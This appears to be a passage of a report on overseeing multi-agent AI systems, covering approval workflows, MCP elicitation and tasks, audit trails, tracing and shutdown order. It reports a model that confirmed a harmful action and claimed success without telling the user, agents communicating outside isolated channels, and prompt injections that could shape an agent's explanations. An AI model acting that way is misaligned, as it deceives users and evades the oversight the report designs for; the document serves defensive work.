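In Kaptein and colleagues' design, the engine updates the shared record after a step finishes. If the advisory agent can start several steps at once, the engine might approve the question before the record shows that the agent has read the deal file. To prevent this, the engine should record the barrier before it releases the file. The entry should also remain after the task ends. Otherwise the agent could save a note about the takeover, finish the task, and contact the trading agent in a new task with no barrier on record.

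A rule this strict also blocks harmless questions, such as whether a market is open on a public holiday. The institution could provide a separate source for such facts, or let a compliance officer approve individual questions. It shouldn't let the advisory agent decide which questions are harmless, because that agent has the restricted information.

The shared record covers only agents whose steps pass through the policy engine. Kaptein and colleagues note that when an outside provider supplies logs but doesn't let the company intercept actions, the company can detect violations only afterwards. If the provider's A2A agent is opaque, the company may not even get a detailed log. It should then assume that the agent still has everything it has received, including data from earlier tasks.

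### Evidence on failures between agents

In Peters-Gill and colleagues' experiment with CaMeL, an attacker's instruction reached one agent through a request from another. The experiment tested deliberate attacks, so its rates are weak evidence about ordinary mistakes. For example, an agent might summarize "use audited figures only" as "use the latest figures", and the next agent would correctly follow the altered instruction. The risk of such errors grows with the number of handovers. If each handover had an independent 5% chance of losing an important condition, a chain of four would lose it about 19% of the time. The 5% is an assumption, and a company would have to measure the rate for its own agents.

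The company can test handovers by giving the first agent tasks with known conditions and checking whether the last agent still observes them. Other runs should include a planted instruction in one agent's reply, a reused token and a request that crosses an information barrier. The company should also count how many ordinary tasks the agents complete, because agents that refuse every handover would pass all the security tests.

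The agents in such a test may also communicate outside the official channel. METR found that OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had done this in July 2026. A company should therefore check that its agents are isolated by trying to pass a message between them through shared files, caches and other shared services.

### Purchases and agreements between organizations

When an agent buys something, the seller needs evidence that a person authorized the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides this through mandates, which are signed statements of what the agent may buy. In the September 2025 version, a user who is present signs a cart mandate for particular items at a particular price. If she won't be present, she signs an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a price limit and a deadline.

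Suppose the finance employee signs a mandate that lets the report agent buy one set of market data for at most £500 by Friday. The seller can verify her signature and reject an order for £700. The mandate doesn't show that the agent chose well, because a hostile web page could steer it to a worthless £499 data set that meets every condition. The company can reduce this risk by naming approved sellers in the conditions, or by requiring a cart mandate once the agent has found a particular product.

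Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* reports that the identity company Proof has launched x401, a protocol that lets an online service check who authorized an agent's actions. Proof presents it as a complement to AP2, which records the user's instructions and approvals. A valid signature on a mandate doesn't establish that the finance employee has authority to sign for her company, so a seller might use x401 to check.

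The proposed Legal Context Protocol would let agents find and verify a deal's legal terms, each side's consent and the procedure for resolving a dispute. The American Arbitration Association is introducing it with the technology company Integra Ledger and a coalition that includes Google and IBM. Any organization with a web server could adopt it, without a blockchain or an intermediary. The association's business is resolving disputes, so it would benefit if agents routinely agreed to arbitration. A company should check that its agent can't accept terms merely by reading them, and should use its own policy engine to list the terms it accepts. Publishing terms in a standard format doesn't settle whether a court would enforce them.

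China is taking a more centralized approach to identity. Biometric Update, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that the country plans a unified system to manage the identities of all AI agents, as part of its first national standard on connecting them. The standard, "Artificial Intelligence Agent Interconnection", has seven parts and is meant to support secure dealings across domains. A common identity system could spare companies from verifying every partner separately, but it would also make them depend on one authority's decisions and security. A company with partners inside and outside China may have to support more than one system.

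### Open interoperation and closed networks

The main argument for open standards is that companies use agents from many suppliers. According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), common protocols are meant to save businesses from building a separate connection for each combination. Without them, twenty companies that all deal with one another would have to agree on 190 message formats, one for each pair. Standard task states also make it easier for a company to replace a vendor without rewriting its controls.

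A closed network admits only agents that someone has already checked. Its members can agree on limits, logs and an emergency contact before any work begins. This is safer for confidential data, because A2A can't verify that an unfamiliar agent will act as agreed. The drawback is the administrative work. AGNTCY points out that without a newer registration method, someone has to register each agent with each partner, exchange a secret and manage it afterwards. A company with 10 agents and 20 partners would have 200 registrations to maintain.

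The OpenID Foundation's group argues that manual lists of trusted partners don't scale, and recommends federation. In a federation, members agree on a few organizations whose signatures they trust, and those organizations vouch for other members' keys and details. A company can then check a new partner automatically, and members don't have to email each other when their keys change. If the check fails, the system must refuse the connection rather than use an old list of keys. The group expects large organizations to run their own trust arrangements and smaller ones to join an existing scheme. The group's members work on identity standards, and OpenID Federation is one of the foundation's own, but the administrative problem they describe is real.

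A company can use an open protocol and still limit which agents its own agents contact. The report agent, for example, can use A2A's standard messages and states but contact only the three research vendors in its register entry. Federation could keep those vendors' keys up to date while the company decides who is on the list. An agent that handles only public information and holds no credentials could contact unfamiliar agents more freely, provided the company treats their answers like any other material from the web.

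## Deciding when a person must approve

When a policy engine pauses an email or another agent asks for more authority, somebody has to decide whether to allow it. A person can review every important action of one agent, but the work grows with the number of agents. If a company runs 200 agents and each takes 30 actions a day that need approval, people must review 6,000 actions a day.

200 agents × 30 actions = 6,000 requests a day

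6,000 requests × 1 minute = 100 hours

100 hours ÷ 8 hours = 12.5 working days

At one minute per request, the company would need 13 people who did nothing but review requests. A minute is too short to compare a quarterly report with its sources, and at five minutes per request the company would need 63 people.

### How people respond to approval requests

Most of the evidence concerns coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably for harmless commands, so this rate doesn't prove that users approve carelessly. Their settings are more revealing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a request. Many of these rules allow any Python program to run, and a Python program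 can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. Anthropic concludes that, with experience, people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

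That is plausible, but many interruptions have little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17% came when the agent was slow or doing too much. Interrupting an agent also can't recall an email it has already sent. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting.

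The same study examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If other companies' agents are similar, reviewers could concentrate on a small share of actions. However, Anthropic's model classified the calls, and nearly half of them were for software engineering. The study also considered each call alone, so it would miss the danger of an email sent after a query to a confidential database.

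Poorly designed requests add to the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

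### Whether reviewers notice harmful actions

Anthropic also tested reviewers in a study with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught six that the classifier missed.

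The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. A reviewer who handled one request a minute would reach that point within the first hour. If the same decline occurs in office work, 13 full-time reviewers would give the company very little protection.

Anthropic published these results while promoting the automated check, and the testers weren't risking their own projects. The study measures how people respond to one dangerous request among many routine ones. A finance director who reads a single email before it goes to investors would probably do better, so the 13.6% shouldn't be applied to every kind of review.

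Explaining what an action would do may also help reviewers make better decisions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared an ordinary log with a display that used the same evidence to explain an action's consequence. Reviewers who used the display approved fewer unsafe actions, understood the actions better and decided faster, but the sample was too small to confirm the difference in approval rates.

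A company can test its own reviewers by mixing necessary requests with ones that go too far. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used 18 actions per participant, 11 that were necessary for the task and seven that went too far. Afterwards, participants marked each action that had run as acceptable, unwanted or uncertain. The company should count needless refusals as well as harmful approvals, because a reviewer who refused everything would block every harmful request in the test.

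### How someone can approve an email without knowing its sources

Suppose the report agent proposes an email to an investor, and the approval screen shows the address and the full text. One sentence reads, "We expect orders from two large accounts to fall in the spring." The employee checks the spelling and the revenue figures, finds nothing wrong and approves the email.

An employee approved every word of an agent's email, but she didn't know that one sentence disclosed confidential contract talks. The agent had taken that sentence from confidential notes it read 30 steps earlier. A better approval screen would show her where the sentence came from and that the notes were confidential.

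| What she needs to know | Ordinary screen | Better screen |
|---|---|---|
| Who will receive it | The email address | The address, where the agent found it and whether anyone has confirmed it |
| What it contains | The text | The text, with links to any restricted records the agent used |
| Why the agent is sending it | Nothing | The employee's original request |
| What will happen | "Send email" | "This may send confidential customer information outside the company" |

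The host should build this screen from the execution path and provenance labels rather than the agent's own explanation, because an agent misled by a prompt injection could describe a leak as routine. The labels can show that the agent had the notes in its context, but often can't prove that a particular sentence came from them. The screen may therefore list some records that had no effect on the email.

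The approval must also apply only to the email she saw. The host can store a hash of the recipient, text and attachments, and cancel the approval if any of them changes.

### What one approval can cover

A company can ask a person to approve each action, a plan, a class of actions within limits, or only the actions that a rule or model flags.

| Approval covers | What the reviewer must see | What it permits | When it lapses | How it fails |
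|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action | The exact content, its sources and its effect | That action, once | After use, after any change or after a short time | Reviewers see too many requests and stop reading them. |
| A plan | The steps, tools, data and recipients | The listed steps | When the task ends or the agent departs from the plan | Important details appear only after approval. |
| A class of actions | The limits and the most harmful action they allow | Any action within the limits | On a fixed date or when the agent's definition changes | The limits are too broad, or permitted actions cause harm together. |
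| Flagged actions | The action and the reason for the flag | The flagged action, once; other actions need no approval | As for one action | The rule or model fails to flag a harmful action. |

People seem to examine plans more closely than single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users probably make some of those rejections because they prefer another method, so the rates don't measure how well people detect danger. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce the number of requests.

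The report agent's plan might be to read the customer records, compare the ledgers and email the results to investors. As with a script, the email doesn't exist yet when the employee approves the plan, so it needs its own approval later.

Class approval suits repeated work, such as reading the current quarter's ledgers. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested ConLeash, which lets users set the limits of a permission and then allows later calls within those limits. In a study of 16 people, permissions they had already granted covered 41.9% of tool calls, and 15 participants preferred ConLeash to the ordinary prompts. Before the test, 13 of the 16 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss requests, and only three said they read requests carefully.

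The sample is small, and the researchers were testing their own design. Even if a company achieved the same reduction, it would still have about 3,500 of its 6,000 requests left, or 58 hours of work at a minute each. Class approval therefore needs to be combined with other methods.

Flagging can reduce the work much further. If rules flagged 2% of the 6,000 actions, reviewers could spend five minutes on each of the 120 requests and finish in ten hours. A fixed rule might flag every email to a new recipient, while a graduated risk score could put the most serious cases first. The company should also inspect a random sample of unflagged actions, since otherwise it won't learn what the rules miss.

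Some systems ask a model to decide which actions need a person's approval. *Magentic-UI* (2025) instructs its model to request approval for purchases, emails and other irreversible or harmful actions, and to ask when unsure. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found in May that screening actions by risk had not yet reached commercial products. Anthropic's auto mode is close to this design, and in August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans.

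Auto mode blocks a risky action and lets the agent look for a safer one. It escalates to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This prevents the agent from arguing for a bad action and keeps injected text in tool results away from the classifier. But a classifier like this on the report agent would receive the customer query and the email, not the customer records. It couldn't detect that a sentence repeated a confidential note, so the company would still need a rule based on provenance labels.

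In an early test on 10,000 real tool calls, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond the agent's instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, someone who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite its history. A sample of 52 is too small for a precise error rate, and the later figure of 89% came from a different test.

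*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticizes commercial agents for typically making users choose between frequent approval requests and review by a model they have little control over. A company can keep some control by applying fixed rules before the model's review, such as requiring a person to approve any email that contains customer data.

Letting the working agent decide when to ask is riskier. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on tasks where facts on separate screens combined to make an action harmful, such as booking an MRI scan for a patient with a pacemaker. When asked whether to proceed, models with reasoning turned on said to stop in 90–97% of harmful cases. Yet during the tasks, one model wrote down the conflict in 81–87% of its harmful runs, confirmed the action anyway and reported success without telling the user. A component outside the agent therefore has to request approval.

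### How an MCP server asks the user a question

Sometimes the tool server has the information that shows a person must be asked. Supabase, a database company quoted in the July announcement from Model Context Protocol (MCP), plans to have its tools request confirmation from users of the cost of a new project or of a query that would delete data. MCP calls such a request an elicitation. Under MCP's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the report agent's email server could use one as follows.

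1. The client calls `send_email` with the recipient and text.
2. The server ends that request with a result of type `input_required`. The result contains a question and can include `requestState`, the value that lets the server resume the work later.
3. The host shows the question and identifies the server that asked it. The user can accept, decline or close the window, which counts as a cancellation.
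4. The client repeats the original call under a new request identifier. It adds the answer in `inputResponses` and returns `requestState` unchanged.
5. The server checks the answer and sends the email, or asks again if something is missing.

Developers who started from the release candidate need to check their field names. Its example used `inputRequired` and a shorter format for the question, while the final specification uses `input_required` and puts the question in a full `elicitation/create` request. The design document, *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Roth, McCaffrey and Zimmerman, 2026), recommends that clients treat unknown result types as invalid, so a server that uses the old name may fail.

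Previously, a server usually had to keep a connection open or store the unfinished call while it waited for the user's answer. Roth and colleagues note that a user might take days or months to respond. By then, the agent's permissions or the ledger figures may have changed, so the policy engine should recheck the call before the host resends it.

A dishonest client could alter `requestState`, so the server must check its integrity whenever it affects what the server permits. Model Context Protocol also recommends that `requestState` include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a hash of the important parts of the original request. The hash lets the email server refuse an answer that the client attaches to a different email. A client could still use the same approval twice before it expires, so the server must keep its own record of used approvals to avoid sending a duplicate.

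A server may send the user a question only while it is handling a request from the client. Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with a Client request* (2026) gives two security reasons for this rule. The user can see that the question came from something she started, and the client can assess why the server needs the answer. A question about an email recipient makes sense during `send_email` but would be suspicious during a currency conversion. Earlier versions of the protocol only recommended tying questions to client requests. The rule is less helpful when the agent made the request on its own initiative, so the host should also show the user's task and the agent's latest action.

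A hostile server can still ask a misleading question during a genuine call. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) therefore forbids servers from using forms to request passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials. Answers to a form pass through the client, where they could end up in a log or the model's context. NIST warns that an agent with a user's credentials could impersonate that user.

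If a server needs a secret, it must send the user to a web page outside the MCP client. Before opening the page, the client must show its domain and get the user's consent. She enters the secret on that page, and the server stores it under her identity. An "accept" response in this case means only that she agreed to open the page. To learn whether she finished, the client repeats the original call.

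A server's questions to the user can't replace the host's own approval screen. An email server has no record of what the agent read earlier, so it can't warn the employee that the agent read confidential notes. It also can't verify that a person clicked "accept", because the client supplies that answer. For a payment, the bank may need to confirm directly with the customer.

### Where human approval is still worth its cost

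People can know things that no rule or model has access to. The finance director may know that an investor has signed a confidentiality agreement, or that a customer has just asked the company to keep its plans private. Approval also shows who accepted responsibility for an action. Some laws require human oversight, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

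NIST's warning about consent fatigue applies to this defence too. NIST compares the problem to attacks in which criminals send repeated sign-in notifications until the victim accepts one. If an employee clicks "allow" just to keep an agent working, the log records her approval but gives little evidence that she understood the action. An attacker who controls an agent could cause this by making it send many approval requests. The host should limit the number of requests and pause the agent if they suddenly increase.

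The company could give the report agent standing permission to read the current quarter's ledgers, and approve its research plan once. A person would then review the final email with its sources, and separately confirm any new recipient. If nobody answered before the deadline, the email would not be sent. An employee who gets two or three such requests a quarter has time to read them, and the company can occasionally plant an error to check that she does.

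## Keeping a usable record and stopping an agent

Suppose that in November a customer learns that the report agent's October email told an investor about its confidential plans. The company has to establish what happened, and it may want to stop the agent while it does so. An investigator should be able to answer five questions from the company's records:

- Which agent acted, and which version of it?
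- For whom was it working?
- What authority did it have?
- What information did it have when it acted?
- Which rule or approval allowed the action?

An early assistant's chat log was enough to answer most of these questions, because it held the request, every tool result and the reply. The report agent's chat log may contain only the employee's request and the words "Report sent", since a script made the tool calls. The finance server logs its own queries, the authorization server logs tokens, and the vendor has whatever it chose to keep about the competitor research. Matching these logs by time doesn't work well if several agents were busy in the same minute.

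MCP no longer has sessions, which were one way to group an agent's calls. Nwodo and Garg (2026) argue in *Governance as Infrastructure* that each request must now leave its own lasting record, because successive requests may go to different copies of a server, leaving no single copy with the full history.

### What one entry should contain

Nwodo and Garg list the minimum fields for such a record, including the delegation chain, the operation, its arguments, the policy decision and the data it touched. The entry below applies their list to the report agent's email and adds the agent's definition hash, its memory version and the human approval.

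| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Action and time | Action 7031, proposed at 14:02:10 and finished at 14:02:12 on 20 October |
| Agent | Report agent, running copy 12, with its definition hash and exact model version |
| Acting for | Finance employee, with no other agent in between |
| Authority | Token number 58, with permission to send email until 14:50 |
| Operation | `tools/call` for `send_email` on the company's email server |
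| Arguments | Investor number 31, with a hash of the text and attachments |
| Information | Third-quarter ledger snapshot, customer records at level 3, the vendor's price artifact, and item 204 from memory version 61 |
| Decision | Allowed under version 3 of the external email rule, with approval number 302 from the finance employee |
| Result | The email server accepted the message |
| Trace ID | The identifier that other systems recorded for the same task |

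The entry contains the token's number but never the token itself, because anyone who could read the log could then use the token. If a call uses an identifier such as a `snapshot_id`, the entry should also record whether the server confirmed the caller's right to use it. Nwodo and Garg point out that without this record, an investigator can't distinguish legitimate use from forgery.

A component outside the agent should write the log entry for an action in two parts, one before the action and one after it. If the host crashes in between, investigators can see from the first part that the action, such as sending an email, may have happened. The gateway also needs its own entries, because a call it refuses never reaches the tool and so won't appear in the tool's log, even though it may have been an attack.

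### Following a task through several systems

Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), gives separate systems a shared identifier for one piece of work. Its main field, `traceparent`, looks like this:

```
00-7ac3e91b5d2f4086a1c7be03f95d6e24-3b9f20c8d17a45e6-01
```

The first two digits give the format's version. The long string is the trace ID, which stays the same throughout the task. The shorter string identifies the sender's current step, and the last two digits show whether the sender recorded that step. When the report agent requests a ledger total, the systems use the field as follows.

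1. The host creates a trace ID for the task and a step ID for this call.
2. The client puts both in `_meta`, the part of an MCP request that holds information about the request.
3. The finance server keeps the trace ID, creates a step ID of its own and records the host's step as its parent.
4. The server passes the trace ID and its own step ID to the ledger database, which records the server's step as its parent.

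An investigator who searches for the trace ID can then arrange the steps from all three systems into a tree. Model Context Protocol's design document for these fields specifies the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. Some software already used these names, but a developer who added a prefix to one would have broken the link between logs.

Standardizing the field names doesn't require anyone to record a trace. In a March proposal to add tracing to MCP's Python kit, Kludex (2026) explains that the software records steps only after a developer has configured OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard and toolset for collecting data about running software. The Ruby kit passes the fields through unchanged and leaves each application to connect them to a tracing system, according to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*. A company should therefore check that traces reach its tracing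 system before relying on them.

The chain can break even when every system supports tracing.

| Where it breaks | Consequence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps only a sample of traces | The trace for the October email may be gone | Copy the trace ID into every audit entry, and keep all of those |
| A connection fails before the reply arrives | The client repeats the call under a new request ID, so one action may look like two, or happen twice | Give the action its own number and reuse it for each attempt |
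| A job outlasts the call that started it | The server may start a new trace for the job | Record a link between the two traces |
| The agent saves a memory in April and uses it in July | The two sessions have different traces | Store April's trace ID with the memory |
| An outside agent does part of the work | The vendor may discard the ID or keep no log | Agree on records in the contract, and log every message sent and received |

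MCP's July changelog requires the new request ID in the second row. Nwodo and Garg treat tracing as a way to connect records and warn that it is not an audit trail, because traces are usually sampled and kept only briefly. If the company kept 1% of its traces, it would have only a 1% chance of having the one it needed.

The `baggage` field can carry extra facts along the chain. Kube Agentic Networking, a project for agents that run on Kubernetes, proposes using it to identify the user who delegated authority. This helps an investigator, but any program along the route could change the value. A service should therefore still take the user's identity from the access token. The host should also remove the field from requests to outside companies, which don't need an employee's identifier.

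### Why MCP is retiring its own logging feature

MCP's logging feature lets a server send log messages to the client, and the client can set the minimum severity to report. The July 2026 version deprecated this feature. Van Gent (2026) argues in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* that established logging tools already do the job better, and that the feature adds work for everyone who builds a client or server without adding much value. Local servers should instead write to standard error, the usual output channel for a program's warnings, and servers that need structured records should use OpenTelemetry.

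The earliest version that could drop the old feature is the first one released on or after 28 July 2027. Companies that use the feature have time to replace it, but new software shouldn't depend on it.

Van Gent's reasons make sense for a company that runs its own servers, since it can collect their OpenTelemetry data in one place. The change is less convenient when a vendor runs the server. The old messages came back to the client, but a vendor's OpenTelemetry data normally goes to the vendor's system. The company sees it only if the vendor agrees to share it. The loss is modest, because the server chose which messages to send and those messages were never a reliable audit record.

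### Whether the protocol should require a record

In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, published in September 2026 by the privacy association IAPP, Duraphe says that MCP's latest release improves access control. But he argues that companies still face gaps in accountability because MCP has no built-in standards for tracing and logging. AuthZed's *Auditing and Logging MCP Server Activity for Compliance* says that MCP creates no lasting record of which person triggered a tool call, and that gateways miss calls to local servers. AuthZed sells authorization software as a remedy, but both of its observations are correct.

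MCP now standardizes the field names for tracing, which qualifies Duraphe's point. But it doesn't require clients to send those fields or servers to keep them, and it has no common format for audit entries.

MCP's maintainers acknowledge the problem. Their March roadmap listed audit trails among the difficulties that enterprises face, but they expected most solutions to be optional extensions, to avoid making the base protocol heavier for everyone else (Model Context Protocol, 2026). By August, according to their next roadmap, the enterprise work had mostly improved authorization (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The five new priorities include agent identity but don't mention audit trails. McLuckie (2026), in *7-28 Hands MCP to Platform Teams*, sees the July version as a chance for companies to govern MCP with the same methods as the rest of their infrastructure, which makes record-keeping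 a job for the application and the team that runs it.

That division of work is reasonable inside one company. A hobbyist's weather server doesn't need a bank's audit trail, and a protocol can't make a server's operator write honest entries. It is less reasonable between companies, because without a common format a company has to negotiate with each vendor over which fields to keep and how to hand them over after an incident. An optional extension that defined those fields would solve this without burdening small servers. Until one exists, the company has to put the fields in its contracts.

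### Protecting the record from changes

Someone who has misused an agent may want to edit its log. A company can make edits detectable by storing a hash with each entry that also covers the hash before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

H is the hash function, entryₙ is the new entry and hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash. Changing entry 50 changes its hash and therefore every later one. An administrator who controls the whole log could still recalculate all the hashes, or delete the last few entries. The company should therefore send the latest hash to an outside party regularly, perhaps every hour, and keep the log in an account that neither the agents nor their developers can alter.

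This shows that nobody changed an entry after the last outside copy, but not that the entry was true when the company wrote it. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes a stronger method for parties that don't trust each other. The open-source program cMCP checks each tool call inside a sealed area of the processor, which the computer's operator can't read or alter, and produces signed records of its decisions. The processor also signs a statement of which code and policy it loaded, so an outsider can verify that the approved rules ran.

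Siddique, who is promoting cMCP, acknowledges that the signature doesn't prove the rules were good, and that the record covers the gateway's decision but not what the tool server did afterwards. Researchers have also extracted signing keys from fully patched AMD and Intel systems, using physical access to the machine and equipment that cost less than $1,000. cMCP is still a preview. For the report agent, separate storage and an outside copy of the hash are probably enough. Hardware-signed records would be more useful to two companies whose agents trade with each other, because the companies might later dispute what happened.

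### Privacy and how long to keep entries

A complete log of the report agent's work would contain customer records, investors' addresses and drafts of confidential emails. Bansal's *Building privacy-safe MCP servers* says that MCP supports accountability through detailed audit trails but also creates significant privacy risks under the GDPR. Companies therefore have to plan from the outset for people's right to see their data. A customer could ask for a copy of what the log contains about her, so the company needs a way to search it by person.

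The full text of emails and tool results is safer in a separate encrypted store that few people can open, with only references and hashes in the main log. An ordinary hash of an email address gives little protection, because anyone with a list of likely addresses can hash them all and look for a match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this.

Deletion can conflict with the chain of hashes, since removing an entry would look like tampering. The company can encrypt each person's data with a separate key and calculate the chain from the encrypted entries. Destroying a key then makes that person's data unreadable, but the chain can still be verified. The company should check that its regulator accepts this as deletion.

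How long a company keeps its logs should depend on how long a problem can stay hidden. If investors' contact details remain in the agent's memory for a year, a log that the company deletes after 30 days can't show where a false address came from. The company should therefore keep the log entry for each saved memory at least as long as the memory itself, plus some time for an investigation. Detailed traces are mainly useful for finding faults and can expire after a few weeks. Some agents will also be subject to a legal minimum. The EU's AI Act, for example, will generally require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months.

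### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

An agent's explanation of why it included the confidential sentence may have little to do with what produced the sentence. If an investigator asked, the model would probably give a fluent answer, such as "The investor needed context for the revenue forecast," but it would generate that answer from the text in its context, as it does all its output. An injected instruction could shape the explanation as well as the action. In the SEAM tests, one model noted a dangerous conflict, went ahead anyway and then reported success without mentioning it.

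The investigator can get better evidence by restoring the saved context from just before the email and rerunning the step many times with and without the confidential notes, since a model's output varies between runs. If the sentence appeared in 18 of 20 runs with the notes and in none of 20 without them, the notes very probably led to it. Gao and colleagues used a similar method when they removed corrupted memories and repeated the tasks. The method requires the exact model version, which the provider may have withdrawn.

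The agent's stated reason can still help in deciding which items to remove first. The log should record it as the model's statement, separately from facts such as the recipient and the time.

### The order for stopping an agent

A message telling the agent to stop only adds text to its context, and the model may not follow it. The company needs to act on the systems around the model, in roughly this order.

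1. Halt the loop. The host stops calling the model, freezes any running script and turns off the schedule that would restart the agent. It saves the context and the sandbox for the investigation.
2. Refuse new calls at the gateway. This catches other running copies of the agent and scripts that the host missed.
3. Revoke tokens. The authorization server cancels refresh tokens as well as access tokens. The Agentic AI Foundation connects refresh tokens with work that runs over extended periods, and an agent that kept one could obtain new access after the old token expired.
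4. Cancel long-running tasks on tool servers and outside agents, using the task identifiers that the host has stored.
5. Notify delegates. Each agent that received work must stop, and must pass the notice to any agent it delegated to in turn. The company should also contact the people who run those agents.
6. Quarantine memories. No agent should retrieve what the stopped agent wrote during the suspect period until someone has reviewed it.
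7. Undo what can be undone. A person works through the log of completed actions, starting with those whose harm is still growing.

One switch should trigger the first three steps together, because an agent can make many calls while an administrator looks for the right screen.

Steps 3 and 4 can conflict. A server may accept a cancellation only from the caller that started the task, and the company has just revoked that caller's token. The company therefore needs a separate recovery credential that can check and cancel the agent's tasks but can't start new ones. It should arrange this with each server's operator in advance, since a server that ties tasks to one caller will otherwise reject the recovery credential too.

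The last step depends on the action. The company can delete a draft, reverse an internal ledger entry or ask for a refund, but it can't take back an email that an investor has read. Some actions will have a first log entry but no recorded result, and someone has to check whether they happened before trying to reverse them. The suspect agent shouldn't do this work, because whatever misled it may still be in its context.

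### How long the agent's authority survives

Stopping the loop may take only a second, but other systems can keep acting on authority the agent has already obtained. Suppose the report agent has an access token that lasts 60 minutes. The finance server checks the token's signature and expiry time but doesn't check with the authorization server that the token is still valid. The agent has also given a vendor's agent a 24-hour research task, with permission to buy market data and bill the company. The vendor's agent uses its own accounts.

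| Time | Event | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 14:00 | The report agent receives its token. | Normal work |
| 14:05 | The vendor's agent starts its task. | Normal work |
| 14:10 | The owner stops the agent, and the gateway refuses its calls. | A program with a copy of the token can still reach the finance server by another route. |
| 14:12 | The authorization server revokes the tokens. | The finance server still accepts the copy. |
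| 14:15 | The company asks the vendor's agent to cancel, and it acknowledges the request but carries on. | The vendor's agent can keep buying data. |
| 15:00 | The access token expires. | The vendor's agent can keep buying data. |
| Wednesday 14:05 | The vendor's task ends. | Nothing |

The control panel would show that the agent stopped at 14:10, but the last action on its authority could occur 23 hours and 55 minutes later. The company can calculate the real stopping time from two values for each token or task:

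stopping time = the latest, over all tokens and tasks, of min(e, r)

Here e is when the token or task would end on its own, and r is when the service holding it enforces the company's withdrawal. If the service never enforces it, only e counts. The finance token ends at 15:00 on Tuesday and the vendor's task ends at 14:05 on Wednesday, so the whole agent stops on Wednesday.

The formula also shows that replacing the 60-minute token with a five-minute one would change nothing while the vendor's task could continue. If the vendor had stopped by 14:20, the token would have set the limit, and the agent would have stopped at 15:00. If the finance server had also checked with the authorization server on every call, revocation would have taken effect at 14:12 and everything would have ended by 14:20. Those checks add a delay to each call and make the finance server depend on another service, so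 a company might reserve them for its most sensitive systems.

A company that can't rely on a vendor to cancel a task should assign shorter ones. It could replace the 24-hour task with 24 one-hour tasks and start each only if the report agent is still in good standing. It could also keep control of payment, so that each purchase needs a new authorization.

### What cancelling an MCP task does

Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an extension that lets an MCP server handle a slow tool call without keeping a connection open. The client declares that it supports the extension, and the server decides for each call whether to answer at once or return a task. The task has an identifier, a state and usually a suggested interval between checks. The client sends `tasks/get` to check the state or collect the result, `tasks/update` to answer a question and `tasks/cancel` to ask the server to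 stop.

A server must acknowledge a cancellation but doesn't have to end the work. The task may remain in the `working` state, or it may finish normally because the work was already done. The specification lets a client delete all its information about a task as soon as it has sent the cancellation. That is sensible when the result is no longer needed, but a company stopping a suspect agent should keep the task's identifier and keep checking until the task reaches a final state.

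A task counts as `completed` even if the tool returned an error, so someone has to read the result. A task's time-to-live only limits how long the client can count on the server to keep its record. If the server replies that it can't find a task, it may have deleted an expired record while the underlying job is still running, so the company should look for the job's effects, such as new files or charges.

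In requests to read, update or cancel a task, the `Mcp-Name` header contains the task identifier instead of the usual tool name. A gateway that accepts only permitted tool names would block the cancellation, so it needs a separate rule for these three methods. The specification also allows a server to treat the identifier as sufficient proof of access, so a gateway's log of headers may contain working credentials. FastMCP, a toolkit for building MCP servers, has its own authorization check for all three methods, which its developers describe as stronger than what the specification requires.

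The extension is optional, and support varies between hosts, according to Model Context Protocol. The August roadmap includes work to move the extension into the main specification. A2A's cancellation request has a similar limit, because the agent that receives it may be unable to stop the work.

### Testing the record and the stop

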